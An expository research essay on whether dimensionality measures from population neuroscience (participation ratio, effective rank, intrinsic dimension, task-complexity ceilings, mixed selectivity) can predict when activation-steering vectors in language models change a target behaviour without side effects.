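# What neural population dimensionality research implies for the limits of activation steering

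## Activation steering, neural populations and the argument that connects them

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates text, an operator adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. This makes the text that follows more honest, for example, or more cheerful, or more likely to refuse a request. The method takes little compute, and it appeals to safety researchers because it could give them direct control over traits such as honesty. But it also tends to change behaviours that the operator didn't intend to change, and there is no settled way to predict when this will happen.

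Neuroscientists have spent two decades studying neural population dimensionality. A recording from hundreds of neurons can be plotted as points in a space with one axis per neuron, and the points usually spread out along far fewer directions than there are neurons. Researchers try to measure how many directions there are and explain what determines that number. A language model's internal states are also points in a space with many axes, so the findings might apply to them too. If they do, measuring dimensionality could show when a steering vector will change its target without changing anything else.

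### Inside the model

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of d numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running sum through the layers is called the residual stream. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "game", whose vector differs depending on whether the earlier text is about sport or poaching. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one,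 and repeats the process.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta on which much of the steering literature rests, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so each of its activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Steering moves the point:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and c is the steering strength. The later layers take h′ as input. The steering vector is the same for every prompt.

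Researchers usually build v as a difference in means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from Tübingen, does this for short-sighted choices. One prompt offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. Braun runs the model on it twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter. Braun then subtracts the patient activation from the impatient one and averages the differences over 250 prompts.

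For example, suppose d is 2 and there are only two prompts. The first gives the activation (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 2) without it, a difference of (2, −1). The second gives (4, 3) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is v = (2, 0). The differences in the second coordinate cancelled because they had opposite signs. Steering vectors are averaged over many pairs because differences specific to one prompt should cancel in this way. Steering the activation h = (1, 5) with c = 1.5 gives h + cv = (4, 5).

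The size of c means little unless we also know how long the steering vector is relative to the activation it is added to. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) built vectors for concrete concepts such as Paris, and used one of them to make a neutral story drift towards the Eiffel Tower while staying fluent. Across different sizes of the Qwen3 model, the raw difference vector was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. The paper therefore wrote the push as h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂, where ‖h‖ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and d̂ is the steering direction scaled to length one. Setting c to 0.1 then gives a push one tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer, in any model.

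The usual justification for adding a single vector is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and that distance along this direction represents how strongly the concept is present. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately encoded this way, from a strong version, in which nearly all are, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version is enough for steering to work some of the time. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states that if one direction controls a behaviour, adding it should induce the behaviour, and removing the activation's component along it should suppress the behaviour.

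Steering towards one concept can also change others. Suppose the model encodes a second concept along a direction w of length one. Adding c·v changes the activation's component along w by c(v·w), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In an example Braun cites from earlier work, pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If models encode more than d concepts, as many interpretability researchers think (they call this superposition), some of the directions must overlap. It is less clear how much this simple kind of overlap contributes to side effects in practice, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the angle between two steering directions did not predict side effects on held-out behaviours.

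### The same picture in the brain

The activity of N neurons recorded at the same time can be represented as a point in an N-dimensional space, called the population state space, where each axis is one neuron's firing rate. The point moves as the activity changes. For example, *Identifying and modulating neural signatures of stress susceptibility and resilience*, a study in mice, divided six minutes of recording into one-second bins and used five neurons from each animal, which gave 360 points in a five-dimensional space.

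The points rarely fill the space. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, a study of alert rats, illustrates this with three simulated neurons whose spike counts lie close to a plane. About two dimensions are enough to describe the cloud of points, even though each point has three coordinates.

Finding such a plane in real data starts with the covariance matrix, an N-by-N table. The entry for neurons i and j is the average product of their deviations from their own mean rates, so it is large and positive when the two rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions. The first is the line along which the cloud spreads most, the second is the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The eigenvalues are the variances along these lines, and listed from largest to smallest they form the covariance spectrum. If two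 neurons each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the first principal direction is the one in which both rise together, with variance 1.9. The second, in which one rises as the other falls, has variance 0.1, so 95% of the total variance lies along the first. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, similarly reports that across many brain areas and tasks, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of cells.

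Some clouds of neural responses are curved. For example, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* describes how responses in the primary visual cortex to the tilt of a line on a screen, which is a single circular quantity, form a ring in state space. One number is enough to locate a point on the ring, but the ring does not fit on a straight line.

All of this applies to a language model if we treat the d coordinates of the residual stream as neurons and tokens as moments. Wu, Zhao and Chen give some reason to prefer the population view there too. They found that clamping the single neuron most selective for a concept degraded the model's output, whereas a direction spread over the population steered it.

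Steering shifts every point in the cloud by the same amount, so the cloud keeps its shape. At the layer where the shift is applied, the covariance matrix is unchanged, and so is any dimensionality computed from it. Dimensionality therefore can't detect the shift. It can only describe the activations beforehand, and the hope is that this helps predict what the later layers will do. Changing the prompt alters the cloud in more complicated ways. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared six models' activations for the same texts or images under two different instructions, and tested how complex a map is needed to turn the first cloud into the second. A shift, a rotation and a uniform rescaling explained much of the movement. Only maps that can also stretch and mix directions came close to reproducing the second cloud's arrangement, and these also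 brought the model's answers closer to those it gives under the second instruction.

### Why the limits became a question

Early results were encouraging. In Braun's account, Turner and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for a single text, "Hate", from those for another, "Love", and used the result to shift sentiment and reduce toxicity. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) averaged over hundreds of pairs and changed seven behaviours in two Llama 2 models, including sycophancy and refusal, while lowering scores on a general knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points.

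These were average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them testing a single trait or attitude, and applied them to two chat models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they calculated the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, then fitted a straight line to this difference against steering strength. The slope of the line is the steerability. On several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to produce.

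Part of the spread came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled B than when it was labelled A, although the team had shuffled the labels while building the vectors. When the team added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, but less well on average, and for several concepts they generalised badly. Steerability was correlated between the two models, which suggests that it depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

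Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, revisited 36 such datasets with one of the two models, Llama 2-7B-Chat, and seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked on average, but about a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, yet they steered about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single true direction. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable where the model does not represent the behaviour by a coherent direction. Their evidence comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact percentages may not hold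 for other models or tasks.

Tests on free-form text gave a different reason for doubt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for each task, and prompting beat every steering method. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) lists poor fluency, loss of diversity and unstable off-target behaviour among the failures that others had reported, and attributes them to the assumption that activation space is flat. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that steering in a straight line tends to push a model's predictions away from those it makes naturally.

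Braun's thesis collects the candidate explanations. Steering may push an activation into a region that the later layers were not trained on, or the steering direction may be entangled with those of other features. A constant shift may be too simple for the target behaviour. The right strength may vary between inputs, and the geometry may change with the context. Most of these are claims about the shape of a cloud of points, which is what population neuroscience measures.

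### The argument

Set out as premises, the inference from neuroscience to steering runs as follows.

1. Task complexity, noise and the decay of the covariance spectrum set the dimensionality of a neural population.
2. Comparable quantities govern the activations of a language model.
3. Dimensionality determines how far a push along one direction disturbs everything else.

Conclusion: dimensionality predicts when steering is precise, in the sense that it moves the target behaviour and causes few side effects.

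In the first premise, task complexity and noise are causes that an experimenter can vary, but spectral decay is closer to a restatement of low dimensionality. A spectrum that falls off quickly has few large variances, which is most of what low dimensionality means.

The second requires more than a resemblance. Nastase and colleagues argue that the vector spaces of language models closely parallel neural population codes, and suggest that brains and models have converged on a similar way of handling language. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies the participation ratio, an effective count of dimensions that neuroscientists use for population activity, to the residual stream. But the same formula can be applied to two systems even if different causes determine the result in each. The audit that produced the Paris vector gives some reason for care. In it, Wu and colleagues re-examined four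 neuroscience-style findings in 17 models. They could decode a linear map of world geography from every model. However, whether the responses of number-sensitive neurons looked bell-shaped or monotonic depended on how the neurons were selected, and an asymmetry between languages reversed under a different attribution method.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the simplest case for that premise is geometric. Two directions drawn at random in a space of k dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/k on average. With k = 4,096, the typical cosine is about 0.016, so a push along one direction produces almost no movement along the other. If the activity occupies only 16 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.25, and a quarter of the push carries over. Low dimensionality would then cause side effects because it crowds the directions together. This reasoning assumes that the directions for different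 behaviours are scattered at random and that the model's output responds equally to movement in every direction, and neither is obviously true. High dimensionality could also make steering worse, because noise spread over more dimensions leaves more error in a vector estimated from a few hundred examples.

The argument also compares quantities at different scales. A model's activations at one layer, taken over some body of text, have one spectrum. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely across 40 datasets even with the model and layer fixed, and a single dimensionality figure for the whole population cannot explain differences between behaviours steered within it. For the argument to work, "dimensionality" has to refer to something narrower, such as the activations that one task evokes or the differences between paired examples of one behaviour.

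Several groups that write about steering draw on neuroscience, but each covers only part of the argument. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from a company that studies the internals of models, opens with research on how people represent structured concepts and warns that linear steering vectors will fail where the geometry is more complex than a line. Cheng and Kriegeskorte use representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems through the distances between their responses to the same set of stimuli. Neither work connects the causes of dimensionality to the side effects of steering.

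Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) come nearest in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. In six models and 38 datasets, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations, one of the narrower quantities the argument could rely on instead, and compared it with steerability. The relation was weak, and its sign changed from one family of datasets to another. The separation between the two classes of activation predicted steerability much better. They did not measure side effects, and they point out that better separation might improve steering while harming fluency or performance on other tasks. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does measure side effects and uses the participation ratio, but it calculates the ratio from a table of each vector's effect on each behaviour,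 whereas the argument concerns the dimensionality of the activations themselves.

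## What a dimensionality number measures

Bhattarai and Alhanai's intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* are different quantities. "Dimensionality" can mean any of half a dozen formulas, whose values for the same set of points can differ by a factor of thirty.

### Counts that start from the variances

Most of the formulas start from the covariance spectrum, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The simplest counts how many directions, starting with the one of largest variance, are needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, mention 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience, while *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used 99%. The choice is arbitrary, and the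 count doesn't show how unevenly the variance is spread over the directions it includes. Variances of 70, 10, 10 and 10 give three directions at a 90% threshold, and so do variances of 30, 30, 30 and 10, although the first cloud is much closer to a line.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If K of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is K. If one of those K shrinks but stays above zero, the ratio lies between K − 1 and K, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank. The two correlated neurons from the previous section, with variances 1.9 and 0.1 along their principal directions, have a participation ratio of 2²/(1.9² + 0.1²) = 1.10. Because squaring weights large variances most heavily, a long tail of small ones hardly changes the result.

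The same paper gives an equivalent formula that bears directly on steering. For a cloud centred on zero,

PR = (mean squared length of a point)² / (mean squared dot product of two independent points)

If the points all have about the same length, the average squared cosine between two of them is 1/PR. The geometric case for premise 3 used 1/k for that average, assuming that the activity fills k dimensions equally. When the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces k. This substitution holds only if the directions for different behaviours are scattered in the same way as the activations, which is a large assumption.

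Effective rank treats the spectrum as a probability distribution. Divide each variance by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, …, p_d, then take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₙ ln pₙ)

For the two neurons this gives 1.22. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and that they match when K variances are equal and the rest are zero. They differ when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to small variances, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out.

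Papers compute effective rank in different ways. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) originally defined it using the singular values of a matrix, which for a matrix of centred activations are proportional to the square roots of the variances. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to the variances themselves, as do the figures below. Using square roots flattens the spectrum and can make the effective rank several times larger.

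The spectral exponent α measures how quickly variance falls with rank, rather than counting dimensions. If the n-th largest variance is proportional to n^−α, a plot of log variance against log rank is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues note that α, unlike effective rank, does not change with the width d of the model, which helps when comparing models of different sizes. But a fitting program will return a slope even when the plot is not straight. *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) fitted power laws to brain-scan responses to natural images and got a poor fit in several higher visual areas. For those areas, α is not a meaningful summary, though effective rank can still be computed.

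### One spectrum, several answers

Suppose that d = 4,096 and that the n-th variance is 1/n, so α = 1. The sums are:

Σ 1/n ≈ ln 4,096 + 0.577 = 8.895

Σ 1/n² ≈ π²/6 = 1.645

PR ≈ 8.895² / 1.645 ≈ 48

For the effective rank, each share is pₙ = 1/(8.895 n), and the entropy works out as:

ln 8.895 + (Σ (ln n)/n) / 8.895 ≈ 2.185 + 34.52/8.895 ≈ 6.066

The effective rank is e^6.066, or about 430. The 90% count is the smallest k for which 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k reaches 0.9 × 8.895 = 8.005. That sum is close to ln k + 0.577, so ln k is about 7.43 and k is about 1,680.

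If the variances fall as 1/n² instead, the participation ratio of an infinite spectrum is (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5, and it is almost the same for 4,096 terms.

| Measure | Variances fall as 1/n | Variances fall as 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent | 1 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 2.5 |
| Effective rank | 430 | 5.1 |
| Directions for 80% of variance | 690 | 3 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 1,680 | 6 |
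| Directions for 99% of variance | 3,750 | 60 |

An author could correctly call the 1/n cloud low-dimensional, because its participation ratio is about 1% of the available dimensions, or high-dimensional, because 90% of the variance takes 41% of them. The first 48 directions hold half the variance, and the other half is spread thinly over the remaining 4,048.

The simple overlap argument should use a dimensionality of 48. Two directions scattered like the activations then have a typical cosine of 1/√48, or about 0.14, compared with 0.016 when the variances are equal.

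The effective rank of the 1/n cloud also depends on convention. It is about 430 when computed from the variances and about 3,140 when computed from their square roots. Doubling d to 8,192 raises the participation ratio to 56 and the variance-based effective rank to about 660, while α stays at 1.

These figures assume that the true variances are known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample, and a small sample makes any cloud look low-dimensional. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses PQ/(P + Q) as a benchmark for the participation ratio of a P-by-Q table of pure noise. For 250 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the benchmark is about 236, so a measured participation ratio of 236 is no evidence that the activity is confined to a small part of the space.

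### Embedding dimension and intrinsic dimension

All the counts so far are linear, meaning they measure how many straight directions the cloud occupies. Jazayeri and Ostojic separate three quantities that neuroscientists often conflate. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions that the structured part of the activity occupies, which researchers estimate with a variance threshold or a participation ratio. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the surface. A flat ring has embedding dimension two and intrinsic dimension one. If the ring twists through more directions, its embedding dimension can be much larger, but its intrinsic dimension is still one. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a twisted ring like this in recordings from cells that track the direction of a mouse's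 head.

They propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population encodes, and embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes them. A higher embedding dimension makes it easier for downstream neurons to read out one variable without interference from others, but somewhat reduces generalisation. This is close to the premise the steering argument relies on, since a side effect is a kind of interference. But they add that direct evidence that the brain separates its readouts this way is still lacking.

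Estimating intrinsic dimension takes a method that works on curved surfaces. The Two-NN estimator looks only at each point's two nearest neighbours. On a small enough scale a smooth surface is nearly flat, and the volume within distance r of a point grows as r^m, where m is the intrinsic dimension. Suppose the second-nearest neighbour is at distance r₂. If the density is even, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere closer than that, so the chance that it lies within r₂/x is x^−m. Therefore

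P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^−m

For half of all points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a plane this is true for a quarter of points, and in ten dimensions for about one in a thousand. The algorithm calculates the ratio of the two distances, r₂/r₁, at every point, plots −ln P(r₂/r₁ > x) against ln x, and takes the slope as the dimension m.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The estimated dimension was 2.01. For a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, the estimate was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 when the largest tenth of the ratios was discarded.

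Two-NN estimates dimensionality at the scale of the distances between neighbouring points, so the estimate can depend on how many points are sampled. Facco and colleagues tested this on a flat plane with tiny noise added in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at two. As they added more points, the distances between neighbours shrank until they were comparable with the noise, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* does something similar with a related estimator, choosing the neighbourhood size at which the estimate changes least.

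Dimensionality estimates can be too high or too low. Facco and colleagues report overestimates for Gaussian clouds, while Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. Hadfield also notes that intrinsic dimension has no unique definition.

In language models, the linear dimension of the activations is much larger than their intrinsic dimension, which allows for curvature. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of mostly 5 to 38 in models whose activations have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that representations span high-dimensional linear subspaces, and that linear and intrinsic dimension grow differently with model size.

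Rotating the whole cloud, like shifting it, leaves every number in this family unchanged. Hadfield lists this among the properties any sensible estimator should have. It is a limitation for steering, because a steering vector has a specific direction. If the cloud rotated while the vector stayed fixed, the vector could go from lying along the direction of largest variance to lying along the direction of smallest variance, without changing any of these numbers.

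### Three right answers for the same cells

Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of the rat brain fire when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded from hundreds of these cells at a time with silicon probes. Their main illustration uses 149 cells from one module, a group whose patterns share the same spacing and orientation, so the ambient dimension is 149.

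Principal component analysis showed that the first six directions explained an especially large part of the variance. Later components were much less related to the rat's position. Six is also the number we would expect from geometry, because a hexagonal pattern is roughly the sum of three plane waves, and representing every shifted copy of one wave takes two linear directions, a sine and a cosine.

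The points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, within those six dimensions. The team confirmed this by counting holes. They replaced each point with a small ball, let the balls grow until they merged, and recorded which holes lasted longest. While the rats foraged in an open enclosure, the data from all six modules had one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity, just as a torus does. Two angles are enough to locate a point on a torus, so the intrinsic dimension is two.

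The answers 149, six and two are all correct. The answer six depended partly on a judgement about which components to treat as noise, and a strict variance threshold could have given a different number.

### The red herring argument

In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, an essay published in the magazine *The Transmitter* on 7 September, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) uses the torus to argue that debates over whether neural activity is "high" or "low" dimensional may distract from the computation itself. Perich recalls that from the early 2000s researchers kept finding that a few components explained most of the activity they recorded, in animals from locusts to monkeys. Later work with large numbers of mouse neurons found that capturing the responses took nearly as many dimensions as there were neurons. Perich thinks these findings probably don't conflict. A sheet of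 paper folded into a crane occupies three dimensions but is still a two-dimensional sheet, and the more useful description depends on whether someone wants to find the wings or read the print. Similarly, a recording of 1,000 neurons that takes 900 principal components to reconstruct may still contain a much simpler structure.

*Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) adds to the doubt about premise 2 of the steering argument. If random networks have the same dimensionality as recorded populations, that number is weak evidence about what a circuit computes.

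Perich proposes that researchers always state which definition of dimensionality they are using, not that they abandon the concept, and there are good reasons to keep it on those terms. The linear count was useful to Gardner and colleagues, who found that the torus stood out most clearly when they first reduced the data to six components. In language models, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* found that linear dimension followed the superficial complexity of the input throughout training, while intrinsic dimension followed the complexity of its meaning by the end of training. Reporting a single number would have obscured this difference. For steering, the participation ratio and the gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension are not interchangeable. The participation ratio estimates how much randomly scattered directions overlap, while the gap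 gives some warning that moving activations in a straight line may take them off a curved surface.

### Four things to count

A precise formula still leaves open what to apply it to. "This behaviour is low-dimensional" could be a statement about any of four things:

- The activations: all the vectors that a layer produces over some body of text.
- The paired differences: the vectors whose average is the steering vector.
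- The control directions: the smallest set of directions that lets an operator induce and suppress the behaviour, whose size is the steering dimensionality.
- The side effects: a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour.

Unlike the other kinds of dimensionality, steering dimensionality can't be read from a spectrum, so researchers have to intervene to measure it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* steers with one, two, three and five directions to find where adding more stops improving control. That number differed between kinds of refusal. It is also only the minimum needed, and a behaviour that needs one direction may have many that would work. Braun and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well.

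A toy model shows how much the four can differ. Let d be 4,096 and let the activations vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is also 4,096. Suppose the behaviour adds the same vector v to the activation for every prompt, so every paired difference is v. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses this idealised case and notes that the first principal component of the differences is undefined because they have no variance. Without centring, the differences have a participation ratio of one. If the later layers read the behaviour only from the component along v, its steering dimensionality is also one.

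*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean before computing its dimensionality measures, so that they describe the spread of the points and not a shared mean direction. But when the points are paired differences, their mean is the steering vector. Dimensionality computed after centring therefore describes how the differences vary around the steering vector and leaves out the vector itself.

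Now suppose the toy model has 50 such behaviours, with 50 perpendicular vectors. Each vector also makes replies more formal, by differing amounts, and every other side effect follows from the change in formality. If the side-effect table leaves out each vector's effect on its own target, all its rows are multiples of one another, so its participation ratio is one even though the vectors span 50 dimensions.

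Measured side effects are also concentrated in a few dimensions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found participation ratios of 4.6 to 4.9 in three models for tables with about 50 rows, against 23 to 26 when it shuffled the entries. These ratios were calculated after putting all the behaviours on a common scale. Without that step the ratio was about 2.3, partly because some behaviours respond much more strongly than others to steering of any kind. Redundancy among the 67 behaviour scores does not explain the low ratios, because the same scores had a participation ratio of 29 to 32 on text from the unsteered models.

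The activations can also have fewer dimensions than the differences. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10,000 along one direction, which depends only on the topic of the prompt, and a variance of 1 along each of 100 others. Their participation ratio is 10,100² / (10,000² + 100), or about 1.02. If both examples in a pair share a topic, subtracting one from the other cancels the variation along the first direction. If the examples are otherwise independent, the differences vary equally along the other 100 directions, so their participation ratio is 100. A researcher who measured only the activations would wrongly expect a single direction to summarise the differences.

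## Task complexity: how many dimensions a task can call for

Premise 1 of the steering argument lists task complexity among the causes of neural dimensionality. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) give the most precise version of this idea in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*. They wanted to explain why recordings from very large circuits have so few dimensions, and they reviewed 20 published experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. The recordings covered between 20 and nearly 1,000 neurons, and in every one a dozen dimensions or fewer captured a large share of the variance.

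### A ceiling on dimensionality

Their explanation starts from the fact that neural activity changes smoothly. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target many times, and each reach lasts T = 600 milliseconds. The activity averaged over these reaches traces a path through state space. The path can't turn instantly, because the pattern across neurons stays similar to itself for a time τ, the autocorrelation time. The path therefore passes through only about T/τ distinct patterns, so it can't span many more dimensions than that.

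The same reasoning applies to anything else the experimenter varies. If the monkey reaches in different directions, the patterns for two angles are similar unless the angles differ by more than some correlation length Δ. Activity explores the most dimensions when it varies with time and with angle independently, so the limits multiply. For a task with K parameters, this gives the neural task complexity:

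NTC = C · (L₁/λ₁) · (L₂/λ₂) · … · (L_K/λ_K)

Here L is the range of a parameter and λ is the distance over which activity stays correlated as that parameter changes. The constant C is √(2/π), or about 0.80, for one parameter and 2/π, or about 0.64, for two. Gao and colleagues proved that the participation ratio of the averaged activity can't exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

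They tested the theory on recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, reaching in eight directions. For monkey H, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, out of a full circle of 2π:

T/τ = 600/126 ≈ 4.76

2π/Δ = 6.28/1.82 ≈ 3.45

NTC = 0.64 × 4.76 × 3.45 ≈ 10.5

If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, a recording of the monkey's whole motor cortex during this task would still have a participation ratio of at most 10.5. The team measured 7.1 from 109 neurons. For monkey G, the limit was 8.6, and the team measured 4.6 from 42 neurons.

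Gao and colleagues couldn't make the task more complex after recording, but they could make it simpler by analysing shorter stretches of each reach, or all the reach directions at a single moment. Dimensionality fell roughly in proportion to the ceiling, which is the most dimensions that the task and the smoothness of the neural activity permit. Discarding two thirds of monkey H's neurons made little difference. They concluded that motor cortex uses about as many dimensions as the ceiling allows. That seems to overstate the match for the full recordings, where the measured values are 68% and 53% of the ceiling, so other constraints may also play a part. The mathematics doesn't guarantee a match either. The paper describes a circuit that changes quickly but amplifies only a few patterns, and its dimensionality stays far below its ceiling.

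Under this theory, if a low dimensionality is close to the number of recorded neurons, the experimenter probably needs to record more of them. If it is close to the NTC, the experimenter needs a richer task. Only a value well below both is evidence of some further constraint in the circuit. The team estimates that letting the monkey reach to any point on a sphere would raise the limit on dimensionality to about 25. Perich similarly thinks we should expect low dimensionality from constrained laboratory tasks, and notes that motor cortex looks higher-dimensional across a broad set of movements.

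Low dimensionality reflects the brain as well as the task, because the experimenter sets the ranges in the formula but the correlation lengths come from the brain. A circuit that distinguished finer differences in angle would have a smaller Δ, and so a higher ceiling in the same experiment. Surya Ganguli, the theory's senior author, told the Simons Foundation in *The Dimension Question* that dimensionality depends on both how complex a task is and how the brain encodes it.

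### Many readouts, or one that carries over

A task sets a ceiling on how many dimensions neural activity can have, and Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that a circuit benefits from using the dimensions available. They studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and rules, while monkeys performed a memory task. Many of these neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of task variables. Nonlinear combinations raise the dimensionality of the population's activity. In these recordings, dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

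Extra dimensions might help by letting a downstream neuron separate stimuli in more ways. Suppose the stimuli are a triangle and a circle, each in red and in blue, and the brain's responses to them lie at the corners of a flat square, with colour along one side and shape along the other. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs can only separate stimuli that lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. It can separate red from blue, or triangles from circles, but it can't separate the red triangle and blue circle from the other two. If mixed selectivity lifts two opposite corners out of the plane, the neuron can separate the stimuli in all three ways.

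The flat square, in turn, helps a decoder generalise to new conditions, as *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates with the same kind of stimuli. A linear decoder trained to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes also works on blue ones, because the direction from circle to triangle is the same for both colours. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define a variable as abstract if a decoder trained under some conditions works under others significantly better than it would if the responses were arranged at random. They also compute a parallelism score, which measures how nearly parallel the variable's directions are in different conditions. They measure flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of a linear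 decoder over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups.

A small model shows how these properties trade off. Let colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let shape s be +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and let the activity be (c, s, εcs), where ε is the strength of the mixed response. The step from blue to red is (2, 0, 2ε) for triangles and (2, 0, −2ε) for circles, so the cosine between the two steps is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²).

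| Mixed response ε | Participation ratio | Cosine between the two colour steps | Gap between the two mixed groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.0 | 2 |

A difference-in-means vector for colour averages the two steps and gives (2, 0, 0), whatever the value of ε. Adding it to the blue triangle at (−1, 1, −ε) gives (1, 1, −ε), but the real red triangle is at (1, 1, ε). The colour is now correct, but the third coordinate still has its value for a blue triangle. The vector contains only the change that the two steps share, so it leaves an error that grows with ε.

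Steering therefore has two competing requirements. The target behaviour's direction must stay parallel across contexts so that the same vector works in all of them. Other behaviours need separate directions, or steering will change them too. When ε is 0, the activity fills only two dimensions, so any third behaviour must be a mixture of colour and shape. Steering colour will change that behaviour unless it depends on shape alone.

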